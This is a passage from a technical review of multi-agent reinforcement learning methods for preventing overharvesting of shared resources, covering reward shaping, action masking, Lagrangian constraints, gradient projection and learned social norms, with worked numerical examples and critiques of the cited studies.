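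After each action, a RAWL·E agent checks whether the lowest well-being in the group has changed. Well-being is the number of steps an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The agent receives a bonus of 0.4 if this minimum rose and nothing if it stayed the same. The general method subtracts 0.4 if the minimum fell, but in the experiments the agent lost 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum and chose another action.

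The bonus does not depend on the size of the change. If the agent instead received the discounted new minimum minus the old one, the term would be potential-based shaping, and its effect on incentives would cancel out. A fixed bonus can change incentives, but under the general method an agent could exploit it by letting the minimum fall in one large step, for −0.4, and raising it again in three small steps, for +1.2.

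Woodgate and colleagues put four agents on a grid with 12 berries, where they could eat berries or throw them to one another. In one scenario, short agents could see only berries on the ground and tall agents only berries in trees. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. The baseline agents were DQN agents without the maximin term. Like the RAWL·E agents, they earned a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry, so they already had some reason to cooperate. RAWL·E agents received less than the baseline agents for finding and eating berries, to offset their extra bonus.

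Over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps, the allotment scenario gave these averages:

| Measure | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Inequality of berries eaten (Gini) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
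| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The fairness gains are large, but the differences in total berries and in the fewest berries eaten by one agent were not statistically significant. Woodgate and colleagues define robustness as the length of the episode, which ends when every agent has died or after 50 steps. Episodes with RAWL·E agents lasted less than one step longer, an effect they classify as negligible. Both groups were close to the 50-step maximum, and the measure does not test whether a norm persists after a shock or the arrival of a selfish newcomer. Under the published settings, health starts at 5.0 and falls by 0.01 a step, which would keep every agent alive throughout. This doesn't quite fit the results, so the experiments probably used other values.

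A more serious limitation for preventing overharvesting is that the agents cannot deplete the berries, because a new one grows somewhere on the grid whenever an agent eats one. The experiment therefore tests sharing rather than restraint. RAWL·E agents more often learned to throw a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. This did not require agents to punish one another, but they had to be able to see one another's well-being and pass berries across the grid.

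In a fishery, the same bonus could encourage overharvesting. If well-being were measured by the fish an agent had stored, five agents taking 1,500 units a turn would raise the minimum well-being every round until the lake was empty. The bonus would help protect the stock only if well-being included the agents' future prospects.

### Predicting rewards from the group's results

A designer who doesn't know the sustainable limit may still be able to tell a good episode from a bad one after it ends. Caftory and colleagues rely on this ability in Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP). A neural network predicts how much reward an agent should get, given its observation and action. The agents then learn with PPO from the predicted rewards instead of from the apples they eat.

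The network learns from comparisons between whole episodes. After each episode, a program calculates a score for the group, such as its total reward from apples. It then takes pairs of episodes x and y and adds up the predicted rewards in each, giving sums Sₓ and Sᵧ. The network's probability that x was the better episode is

P(x better than y) = exp(Sₓ) / [exp(Sₓ) + exp(Sᵧ)]

If the sums are 12 and 10, the probability is about 0.88. If the group actually scored higher in y, training lowers the predicted rewards for the actions in x and raises them for those in y. An action that is common in bad episodes and rare in good ones, such as picking the last apple in a patch, should end up with a low predicted reward.

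With MARP, five PPO agents escaped the collapse that persisted when each was rewarded for its own apples, and they settled into stable cooperation. One version of MARP adds up the predicted rewards of all the agents in an episode, and its network learned to give less reward for an isolated apple than for one with four neighbours. The other version compares the records of individual agents but labels each record by how the whole group did, so a restrained agent in a greedy group is marked down with the rest. Agents trained with this version also escaped the collapse, but its network showed no clear difference between isolated and surrounded apples, so it is less clear what they learned from.

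MARP treats fairness and sustainability as separate goals. When Caftory and colleagues scored episodes only by the group's total reward, the version that compares individual agents achieved a high total, but equality steadily declined. When they multiplied the total by the equality score, the agents at first overharvested more than before, but eventually shared the apples much more equally without lowering the total.

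Multiplying equality by total harvest prevents a group from scoring well merely by being equal. In the earlier comparison of three groups on the lake, equality alone ranks the group that ruined the lake above the group in which two agents did all the fishing. After the multiplication, the group that ruined the lake scores about 24,000 and the other about 240,000. If all five agents followed the share rule of 2.6 percent, they would score about 739,500.

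Caftory and colleagues tested MARP in only one game, with identical agents and a program that scored every episode exactly. People judging episodes would be less consistent. The agents also still had the time-out beam, so some of the recovery could have come from agents keeping one another out of the game. A test without the beam would show whether it did. The study also didn't compare MARP with the simpler option of giving every agent the group's total reward, which had worked well in SocialJax. A designer who can score an episode by its total harvest can already do that, so the case for MARP depends on evidence that agents learn more from its predictions than from the total itself.

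## Constraining the agents' actions or their learning updates

Penalties work through the reward, so an agent can still overharvest if it earns enough by doing so. For more control, a designer can remove forbidden harvests from the agents' available actions. Less strict options are to cap the average amount of violation, or to leave the agents' actions unrestricted and change how they learn from the results.

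### Removing forbidden actions

Suppose an agent in the running example can take 0, 375, 750, 1,125 or 1,500 units. A policy network gives each action a score z(a). It normally turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp z(a). Action masking leaves the forbidden actions out of the calculation:

π(a | s) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b) if a is in C(s), and 0 otherwise

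C(s) is the set of harvests the norm permits at stock s, and the sum runs over the actions b in that set. With a limit of 750 units and equal scores, the agent takes 0, 375 or 750 units with probability one-third each and never takes more.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that the policy-gradient update remains correct on average if the program applies the mask before the softmax. The update then uses the same probabilities that the agent used to choose. If the program instead let the agent choose 1,500 and then cut the catch to 750, the update would credit the choice of 1,500 with the results of taking 750.

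How well a mask prevents overharvesting depends on the limit it enforces. If the limit is 2.6 percent of the stock, purely selfish agents that always take the most allowed can harvest almost 99 percent of the benchmark while learning hardly anything. Under a fixed quota of 750, the same agents can empty the lake without violating the limit, as in the earlier comparison.

An agent trained with a mask also learns nothing about the actions it couldn't take. If all five scores start at 0, and training raises the score for 750 to 3 and lowers the scores for 0 and 375 to −1.5, the masked agent takes 750 on 98 percent of turns. The scores for 1,125 and 1,500 are still 0, so if the designer lifts the mask, the agent immediately overfishes on about 9 percent of turns. In a neural network, where actions share weights, training can also change the scores of forbidden actions, so the figure would be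 hard to predict.

If the agent keeps learning without the mask, it will soon find that taking 1,500 earns twice the reward of taking 750, and it will then act like an unconstrained learner. It has also never encountered a depleted lake, so it has no estimate of how much depletion would reduce its future rewards. The mask therefore has to stay on for as long as the norm is meant to hold.

Training without a mask has a different drawback. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that when an agent learns to avoid an invalid action in states it has visited, the network's shared features cause it to avoid that action in unvisited states too, even where the action is valid. A fishing agent penalized for taking 750 units from a poor stock might become reluctant to take 750 from a rich one. Nobody seems to have tested this in a fishery, but the risk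 is a reason to prefer masks when the limit depends on the stock.

### Deriving violations from written rules

A program can check a catch limit with one comparison, but a norm may also contain definitions and exceptions. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses a separate program, called a normative supervisor, to check actions against such norms. The supervisor translates the written rules and the current state into defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, prohibitions and permissions in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover then checks whether the rules forbid an action.

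Neufeld tested the supervisor on Pac-Man. The rules required Pac-Man to be benevolent and stated that eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover derived from these rules that Pac-Man must not eat blue ghosts, although each one is worth 200 points. A fishery could have one rule against depleting the lake and another that taking more than 2.6 percent of the stock counts as depleting it. The designer could then revise the percentage without changing the prohibition.

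The supervisor can filter out forbidden actions, as a mask does. (If every action breaks a rule, it allows those that break the rules least.) It can also leave the agent free to act and give it a punishment of −1 for each violation during training, recorded separately from the game score. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games on a small board with one ghost and tested them on another 1,000:

| What the agent learned from | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
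|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and punishments | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score and punishments | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

When an agent had trained without the rules, filtering its actions stopped the violations but made it play very badly, because it had never learned to win while following the rules. Punishing violations during training removed about five-sixths of them, and combining punishment with filtering gave the best results. A designer who plans to filter a fishing agent's actions should therefore train it under the same norm.

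Neufeld also claims that the size of the punishment is irrelevant. Neufeld's proof is that if every punishment is ten times as large, the total expected punishment for every policy is also ten times as large, so the policies with the least punishment stay the same. But the agent still has to weigh violations against its score, and Neufeld tested two ways of doing so. One agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of them, so the size of the punishment doesn't affect its choices.

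The other agent multiplies the punishments by a weight w and adds them to the score, so the w needed to deter overfishing depends on the size of the punishment. In the earlier fishing example, overfishing was worth 5,460 and complying 4,710, a difference of 750. If neither choice leads to later violations, w must be more than 750 for a punishment of 1 and more than 7.5 for a punishment of 100. A suitable weight exists, but the designer still has to find it, as with a fixed penalty.

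A drawback of prioritizing compliance over reward is that the agent would give up any amount of fish to avoid a tiny increase in expected violations. And since every violation incurs the same punishment, an agent that is going to break the limit anyway has no reason to break it only slightly. Neufeld acknowledges a related problem with duties that apply only after a violation. For example, a rule might forbid picking from a sparse patch but require an agent that does so to leave the last apple. The supervisor would punish taking the last apple no more than taking any other apple in the patch. Neufeld suggests graded penalties as a remedy. The experiments involved a single learning agent and no shared resource, so they don't show how well the supervisor would work among competing harvesters.

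### Limiting the average violation

A designer can also decide how much violation to tolerate and let the program find the penalty that achieves it. Let J(π) be the expected total reward under policy π, V(π) the expected amount of violation, and d the most that the designer will accept. The agent should maximise J(π) subject to V(π) ≤ d. The usual method combines the two in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

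L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[V(π) − d]

The agent tries to make L as large as possible. Since λd doesn't depend on what the agent does, it learns from r − λv, just as it would with a fixed penalty. Here, however, the program keeps adjusting λ, now called the Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + b[V̂ − d])

V̂ is the violation measured in recent play, and b is a small step size. The multiplier rises when violations are above the bound and falls when they are below it.

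Suppose the harvest limit is 750 units a turn, the designer tolerates an average excess of 50, b is 0.001, and the multiplier starts at zero. If the agents respond as shown in the third column, the first three updates are:

| Update | Multiplier before | Average excess | Change in multiplier | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 750 | 0.001 × (750 − 50) = +0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 650 | 0.001 × (650 − 50) = +0.60 | 1.30 |
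| 3 | 1.30 | 20 | 0.001 × (20 − 50) = −0.03 | 1.27 |

At a multiplier of 0.70, the agent still gains 0.30 from each extra unit after the penalty, so it continues to overfish. At 1.30, it loses 0.30 on each extra unit, so it mostly complies, and the multiplier starts to fall. A penalty weight fixed at 0.70 would never have stopped the overfishing.

Agents need time to respond before the multiplier changes again. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) therefore updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, using a separate network to estimate future violations. If the multiplier changes too fast, it can overshoot, and the penalty may become so heavy that the agents stop fishing. The same could happen with a tolerance of zero. Because the measured violation is never negative, the multiplier could then never fall,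 and every accidental violation during exploration would raise it.

### How agents can meet the bound and still empty the lake

A bound on the average permits individual violations, including large ones. With a tolerance of 50, an agent can take 1,500 units on one turn in 15 if it takes 750 on the others, for an average catch of 800. Five such agents average 4,000 units a round, more than the lake can ever replace, so the designer has to set the limit low enough to allow for the tolerated violations.

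The choice of turns to average over also matters. If five agents take 1,500 units each from a starting stock of 20,000, they exceed the limit by about 12,700 units in total before the lake runs out on the 17th turn. That excess averages 747 units per turn over those 17 turns, but only 12.7 over the full 1,000-turn episode, well below the tolerance of 50. The multiplier would then drop to zero even though the agents had destroyed the fishery. The program should average only over turns before the collapse, or add a separate constraint on the final stock.

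A similar problem can arise across episodes. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) measures violation by adding up the amounts above and below the bound over all episodes and counting the total only if it is positive, so a cautious episode can cancel out a harmful one. The paper proves that this total grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the lake could still collapse in some episodes.

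### Guarantees that fail in a shared fishery

The mathematical guarantees for Lagrangian methods rest on assumptions that selfish harvesters violate. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) proves convergence for teams that share one objective. The proof requires each agent's next state to depend only on its own state and action, but in a fishery every catch changes the stock that all the other agents face. It also requires that some policy keep violations strictly below the permitted level, which is impossible when that level is zero.

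When agents have different interests, there may be no single best policy to converge to. The usual aim is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy without breaking the bound. A game can have several of these, and some may be much worse for the group than others. The guarantee from Ding and colleagues covers two players with exactly opposed interests whose actions don't affect each other's states, so it doesn't cover harvesters, who all benefit from a healthy stock. Ding and colleagues also explain that single-agent guarantees do not carry over, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn and because the joint optimisation problem is not convex, so a method that improves step by step can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

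Amaya-Corredor and colleagues warn that if each agent has its own multiplier and optimises its own Lagrangian, the agents may together break a limit that applies to the whole group. In their method, agents learn separate estimates of future reward and future violations, so a designer who wants to revise a norm can change the multiplier without retraining the agents. They tested the method on teams of up to ten agents that had to reach target positions without colliding, but not on a shared resource.

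### Dividing one penalty among several agents

When a limit applies to the whole group, someone still has to decide which agents should hold back. Cao, Fu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, propose a method for learning this, called Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA). Agent i learns from

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

where N is the number of agents and c is a cost that the group incurs jointly. All the agents share the multiplier λ, which rises or falls with the group's total cost. The share ρᵢ is agent i's part of the responsibility, and the shares add up to 1. If every share is 1/N, the formula reduces to the usual rᵢ − λc.

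Suppose five agents share a multiplier of 1.2, and one agent has a share of 0.4 while the other four have 0.15 each. The first agent loses 2.4 for each unit it adds to the group's total excess catch, so it complies. The others lose only 0.9 per unit and still gain by overfishing. If their overfishing makes the total excess too high, the shared multiplier rises, and above about 1.33 they have a reason to comply too.

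LiRA adjusts the shares by running short trials on copies of the agents. It pauses training, trains several copies for a few updates with the current shares, and measures the group's total reward without the penalty. It uses the results to estimate how changing each share would affect the total, adjusts the shares, discards the copies and resumes training the original agents. In the harvest game, each adjustment used four copies with ten updates each, so the method needs considerably more computing than a fixed division.

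Cao and colleagues prove that different shares can lead to different total rewards at the same total cost, under conditions that include concave payoffs and convex shared costs. In one of their examples, each agent takes on its share of the group's required cut. If five agents each want 1,500 units a round and the group limit is 3,750, an agent with a share of 0.2 gives up 750 units and an agent with a share of 0.3 gives up 1,125. Unequal shares are useful when some agents lose less than others by holding back. If all the agents' losses count equally in this example, equal shares are best.

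They compared LiRA with equal shares and with a separate multiplier for each agent. The average total rewards were:

| Task | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA | LiRA compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (7 agents) | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 18% higher |
| Driving (4 agents) | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 29% higher |
| Building energy (3 agents), thousands | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 | loss 14% smaller |
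| Inventory (400 agents), millions | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 | loss 0.8% smaller |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 29%" comes from the driving task and is relative to equal shares. In Harvest, LiRA gained 18% over equal shares and 12% over separate multipliers. Cao and colleagues did not test unconstrained learners or calculate the socially optimal harvest, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the three methods prevented overharvesting.

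The Harvest result is also uncertain. It comes from three training runs per method, each tested on five episodes. With equal shares, the standard deviation between runs was 12.22, larger than the 7.54 difference between the averages, so the gain could easily be due to chance. LiRA's runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.53.

It isn't clear why the shares would have mattered in Harvest. The group could incur a shared cost of up to 68 per episode, but the average was only 33 with either of the other methods and 37 with LiRA. The multiplier falls when the cost is below the limit. It started at 0.3 with a step size of 0.05, so if the program applied the update in these units, a single update at a cost of 33 would have reduced it to zero, leaving nothing for the shares to divide. The cost may have been higher earlier in training, which would have kept the multiplier above zero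 for a time. Cao and colleagues say that LiRA made better use of the unused allowance, but their theorem covers only limits that the group reaches.

The building-energy task is a better test because the group used nearly all of its allowance. In an episode that Cao and colleagues examined, two of the three buildings were often too cold, so they could save electricity and become more comfortable by cooling less. LiRA gave those two buildings 78 percent of the responsibility. A fishery might benefit similarly if some agents lose less than others by fishing less. But LiRA maximises the sum of the rewards, so it tends to put the burden on whoever loses least. In Demir and colleagues' game, where some agents earned 0.5 per apple and others 1.5, the burden would probably fall on the low earners.

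### Reconciling individual and group gradients

A designer can also change the direction of each learning update without changing the rewards or actions. The projection introduced earlier removes the part of an update that would make violations more common. Two published methods tested in harvest games instead compare the agent's gradient with the gradient of the group's return. Neither method classifies any harvest as a violation, so they encode group welfare rather than a specific norm.

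Kim and Sycara call their method FCGrad. Each agent calculates two gradients, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the group's average return. If the two are compatible, it follows a weighted sum of them. They conflict if their dot product is negative, meaning that a step along one would lower the other return. An agent that is doing worse than the group average then follows its own gradient with the harmful part removed:

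g = g_own − (g_own·g_group / g_group·g_group) g_group

For example, if g_own is (2, 1) and g_group is (−1, 1), their dot product is −1, and the formula gives (1.5, 1.5). A small step in this direction raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's unchanged. If the agent is doing better than average, it instead follows the group's gradient, minus the part that would lower its own return.

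Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step reduces neither return, but the proof considers one agent's update at a time. When several agents update together, one agent's step can lower another's return while leaving the group average unchanged. They also prove that every agent's return approaches the group average if conflicts keep recurring, though they acknowledge this may not happen in practice. Even if conflicts do keep recurring, agents can end up with equal returns from a depleted resource.

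An earlier method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), starts from the group's gradient. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, write the rule in terms of losses, which the agents try to reduce:

g = g_group + ω(g_own + H g_group)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss, and it describes how the loss's gradient changes as the policies change. The term H g_group points in the direction in which the squared length of the group's gradient increases fastest, so stepping against it leads towards a point where the gradient is zero, which may be good or bad for the group. The program therefore sets the sign of ω at each step so that the update moves towards stable points and away from unstable ones.

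AgA takes about 2.7 times as long per step as ordinary individual learning, but in a two-player contribution game it needed only about a third as many steps. It reached a total reward of 2.90 out of a possible 3 in that game, compared with 2.81 for agents trained on the group's reward and 2.32 for selfish agents.

### Results in harvest games

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested AgA in a harvest game with five agents trained with PPO. Over three runs, AgA's total reward was on average 33.55 higher than that of the next best method, which rewards agents for a chosen balance between their own and others' rewards. Equality was nearly the same with AgA's default setting (0.982) as with selfish agents (0.973).

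The comparison may favour AgA. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave it a group objective that also rewards a fair distribution, and they describe using that objective for only one of the other methods. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the objective rather than the gradient adjustment.

AgA did less well when Kim and Sycara tested it in their harvest game with unequal starting positions. It outperformed selfish learning and inequity aversion but not FCGrad. Over four runs, FCGrad had the highest average return and the highest return for the worst-off agent. Its Gini coefficient was 0.093, compared with 0.123 for AgA and 0.182 for agents trained on the group's reward. Inequity aversion produced slightly more equal outcomes, at 0.087, but its returns were poor.

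When the gradients did not conflict, FCGrad worked best in Harvest if the group's gradient had 70 to 80 percent of the weight, and Kim and Sycara used 80 percent in their comparison. A weighted sum with the same 80 percent but no handling of conflicts had lower returns and a Gini coefficient of 0.146, so the projection seems to help. Neither paper compares its harvests with the socially optimal policy.

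Both methods need information about every agent's rewards during training. They also protect the stock only to the extent that doing so raises the group's discounted return. If the agents discount the future heavily enough, nearly emptying the lake would maximize that return, so following the group's gradient would not prevent depletion. A designer who wants to protect the stock even then could use the gradient of expected violations instead, as in the original projection. Neither paper tests that version, and it would still need a penalty or a mask to correct agents that already overfish.

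## Learning the norm from other agents

Catch limits, fairness terms and group gradients all come from a designer or regulator outside the group. Many of the fishing communities Ostrom studied had no such outsider, so they worked out their own rules and enforced them on one another. For learning agents to do the same, each has to learn from the others which behaviour is acceptable, and some mechanism has to enforce it.

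### Why agents leave punishment to others

An agent loses time or reward when it punishes another. Suppose one of the five agents in the running example can deter a violation by giving up 300 units. Deterring it eventually adds 1,000 units to the group's harvest, which the five agents share equally. The group gains 700 units overall, but the punisher gives up 300 and gets back only 200, so it loses 100. An agent that does nothing gains 200. Each agent therefore does better by leaving the punishing to another, and if they all do, nobody punishes. This is called the second-order problem, because agents can free-ride on the punishment that is supposed to stop them from free-riding on the resource.

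Perolat and colleagues' agents avoided this problem only because removing a competitor with the beam directly benefited the agent that did it. A designer can also reward agents for punishing. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*. In this game, two players each earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Along with its own move, each player named a move to penalise. If the other player made that move, it paid the punisher a fine. Some pairs of Q-learning agents ended up defecting without fines, but with a fine of 2, the agents consistently cooperated after about 500 steps.

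However, the payment rewards any correct guess, so it doesn't give players a reason to punish the right behaviour. A player that expects the other to cooperate earns 2 by penalising cooperation and nothing by penalising defection. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) later tested the same scheme in four longer games. In three of them, agents paid to punish did worse than independent learners that could punish but earned nothing for it, because the paid agents pursued fines at the expense of the task.

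### Copying what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, instead reward agents for punishing what the rest of the group punishes. Their method, the Classifier Norm Model, works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a beam, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives the records of the whole group.
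2. Each agent trains its own neural network, the classifier, to predict from such a view whether the group would disapprove. If the classifier gives disapproval a probability of 0.8, its error score is 0.22 if the agent fired and 1.61 if it didn't. Training reduces the average score.
3. An agent that fires earns a bonus α if its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and loses β if the classifier puts it lower. An agent that holds fire gets neither.
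4. After 50 million steps of training, the program freezes the classifiers. The agents keep learning how to act.

The bonus makes up for what an agent loses by punishing, so the method gets around the second-order problem. The designer still builds in the incentive to punish as others do, but the group determines which behaviour gets punished. Agents learn to comply in the ordinary way, because being hit reduces their reward. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points.

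Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games, neither of which involves overharvesting. In one, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster as its share of the total increases. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. The group does best if everyone plants the same colour, but each agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution in the river. Apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind, but each agent has an incentive to pick apples instead.

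In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the penalties from punishment. In the planting game, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average over 20 runs. Agents with the classifier hit each other about as often as those without it in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they punished, not from less fighting.

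In further tests in the cleaning game, returns rose sharply and then fell when the classifiers kept learning throughout. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stop committing a violation, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as wrong. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than those with the full public record.

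The method would be harder to apply in a fishery. In both games, an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and it turns grey after eating, so other agents can identify a free rider on sight. An agent that took 1,500 fish looks the same as one that took 750 unless the program displays their catches. The classifier also learns from whatever agents punish early in training. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that agents may at first simply punish anyone who might compete for a visible berry. In an apple game, such a norm might preserve apples only by keeping agents out of the game, as the time-out beam did.

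### Inferring a norm from what others do

Agents can also learn a norm without seeing any punishment. If a hungry agent walks past an apple, an observer might conclude that picking it is forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, formalise this reasoning as a norm-augmented Markov game. It adds a set of possible norms to the ordinary game, and each agent holds a belief about which of them the whole group follows. Agent i then maximises

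rᵢ − Σₖ PₖCₖvₖ

where Pₖ is the probability the agent gives to norm k, Cₖ is the cost it attaches to violating that norm, and vₖ is 1 if it has violated the norm and 0 otherwise. The product PₖCₖ does the work of the penalty weight λ, except that it grows as the agent becomes more certain that the norm exists.

After watching another agent act, the observer updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new P(norm) ∝ P(action | norm) × old P(norm)

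The observer calculates how likely an action is by assuming that the other agent knows the norms and plans accordingly. It computes the value Q of each available action with and without the norm, and takes each action's probability to be proportional to exp(Q).

Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.20 to a norm against picking apples from sparse patches. Picking the apple is worth 1, leaving it is worth 0, and a violation costs 2, so under the norm picking is worth −1. Without the norm, the other agent would leave the apple with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With the norm, it would leave it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If it does leave the apple, the new belief is

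(0.73 × 0.20) / (0.73 × 0.20 + 0.27 × 0.80) ≈ 0.40

Repeating the calculation for further apples gives:

| Apples left unpicked | Belief in the norm | Expected cost of picking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

After two observations, the expected cost exceeds the apple's value of 1, and the observer would stop picking such apples too. The inference depends on knowing what the other agent wanted. If the apple was so far away that picking it was worth 0 even without the norm, seeing the agent leave it would raise the observer's belief in the norm only from 0.20 to 0.31.

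Considering every combination of norms would take too long, so Oldenburg and Tan's agents update their belief in each norm separately. To simplify the decision about whether to comply, some agents follow every norm whose probability passes a threshold, while others draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs, follow it for 10 steps and draw again.

These agents plan ahead instead of learning to act by trial and error. They have a reasonably accurate model of the environment and of one another, and they can see everything that happens. This helps explain why a learner picked up most of the group's norms within 300 steps, when agents that learn norms without such a model need millions. However, planning requires more computation at every decision, and a designer may not have a good model of a real fishery.

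The learner also inferred many norms that did not exist. Oldenburg and Tan placed it with three experienced agents that followed five of 68 possible norms. By the end of an episode, it had accepted 83 percent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. The experienced agents had never done so, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty.

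### What the inferred norms achieved

Oldenburg and Tan's environment is a game in which apples regrow more slowly as a river gets dirtier. They compared groups whose three experienced agents followed all five norms with groups whose experienced agents followed none. With the norms, the group's total reward rose throughout the episode, and few apple fields dried out. Without them, the total did not rise steadily, and the share of dried-out fields grew quickly.

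The comparison is limited as evidence about harvest limits. The prohibition on eating apples in sparse areas had little effect on its own, perhaps because the apples agents gave up roughly offset the apples it saved. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the obligation to clean the river. The designers also gave the experienced agents their norms at the start, so three of the four agents hadn't learned their norms from other agents. The groups without norms consisted of planners, not unconstrained learners, so their results aren't comparable with those of PPO or DQN agents in other apple games.

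A norm that agents learn from one another also has to survive when members leave. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents, two in each of three roles. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps and was then replaced by a newcomer with little belief in any norm. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations faded, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them.

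A newcomer could learn a prohibition by watching all five of the other agents, but it could learn the duties of its own role only from the one other agent in that role. Drawing a new set of norms every 10 steps probably made duties even harder to learn. If an agent believes in an obligation with probability 0.8 and must draw it three times in a row to fulfill it, the agent will finish the task only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and otherwise observers will see the duty neglected. This is fairly encouraging for fisheries, since a catch limit is a prohibition that applies to everyone. But the limit has to exist first, because agents can't learn restraint by watching a group in which everyone overharvests.

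### Punishing in proportion, and only when it works

Inferred norms still rely on agents that are averse to violating them. If some agents maximize only their own harvest, the others need a way to deter them, and the second-order problem returns. Tang and colleagues added a punishment action to several standard learning methods and found that this often failed to produce cooperation. The agents either did not learn to punish effectively or did not learn that defecting would lead to punishment.

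Their alternative, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, removes the decision to punish from the policy. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. The network gives every action a probability, and any action with an above-average probability counts as a defection. If five actions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.2, so the first action receives the full punishment, the second receives three-quarters of it (0.3/0.4), and the others receive none.

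The agent starts by punishing every defection. It then checks at intervals whether the other agent has been defecting less, and lowers the probability of punishing according to how often punishment has failed. If punishment failed in two of the eight intervals counted, the probability is 0.75. The agent therefore stops wasting reward on punishing opponents that never respond.

Because a formula decides when to punish, no agent can leave punishing to others. This is clearest in Tang and colleagues' proof for a public goods game. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which the program triples and divides equally. A selfish agent loses 0.4 by contributing, since it gets back only 3/5 of its unit. If the other four each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing is worthwhile when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. The cost of punishing doesn't affect this threshold, since an agent bears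 it whether or not it contributes. In training, however, the cost did matter when fines were small. With a fine of 0.2, agents learned to cooperate fully only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, while with a fine of 0.3 they did so at every cost tested.

The closest test to overharvesting was a foraging game with 12 agents. Ordinary berries were worth 3 points. Some agents could also take forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently cut the value of ordinary berries to 1. Adaptive punishment stopped these agents from taking forbidden berries, and the group earned 439 points. When an untrained network replaced the one that detects defections, the group earned only 61. The group also earned 439 when agents punished every detected defection instead of lowering the probability of punishment. Learning agents soon stopped defecting, so lowering the probability mattered only against opponents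 programmed never to change.

These totals leave out both the fines and the cost of imposing them. In the foraging game, the harm comes from picking the wrong kind of berry, not from picking too many. The detector trains on the reward an agent receives at the same step as the action it evaluates, but overfishing a healthy lake lowers others' catches only later. A version for fisheries would probably have to predict the effect on future catches, which is much harder.

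### Taking turns without punishment

Agents can sometimes coordinate without punishing anyone or having beliefs about norms. Danassis and colleagues gave their fishing agents one extra observation, a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week. The number carried no information about the fish, and the agents' rewards stayed the same. Each agent learned independently with PPO and still could not observe the fish stock.

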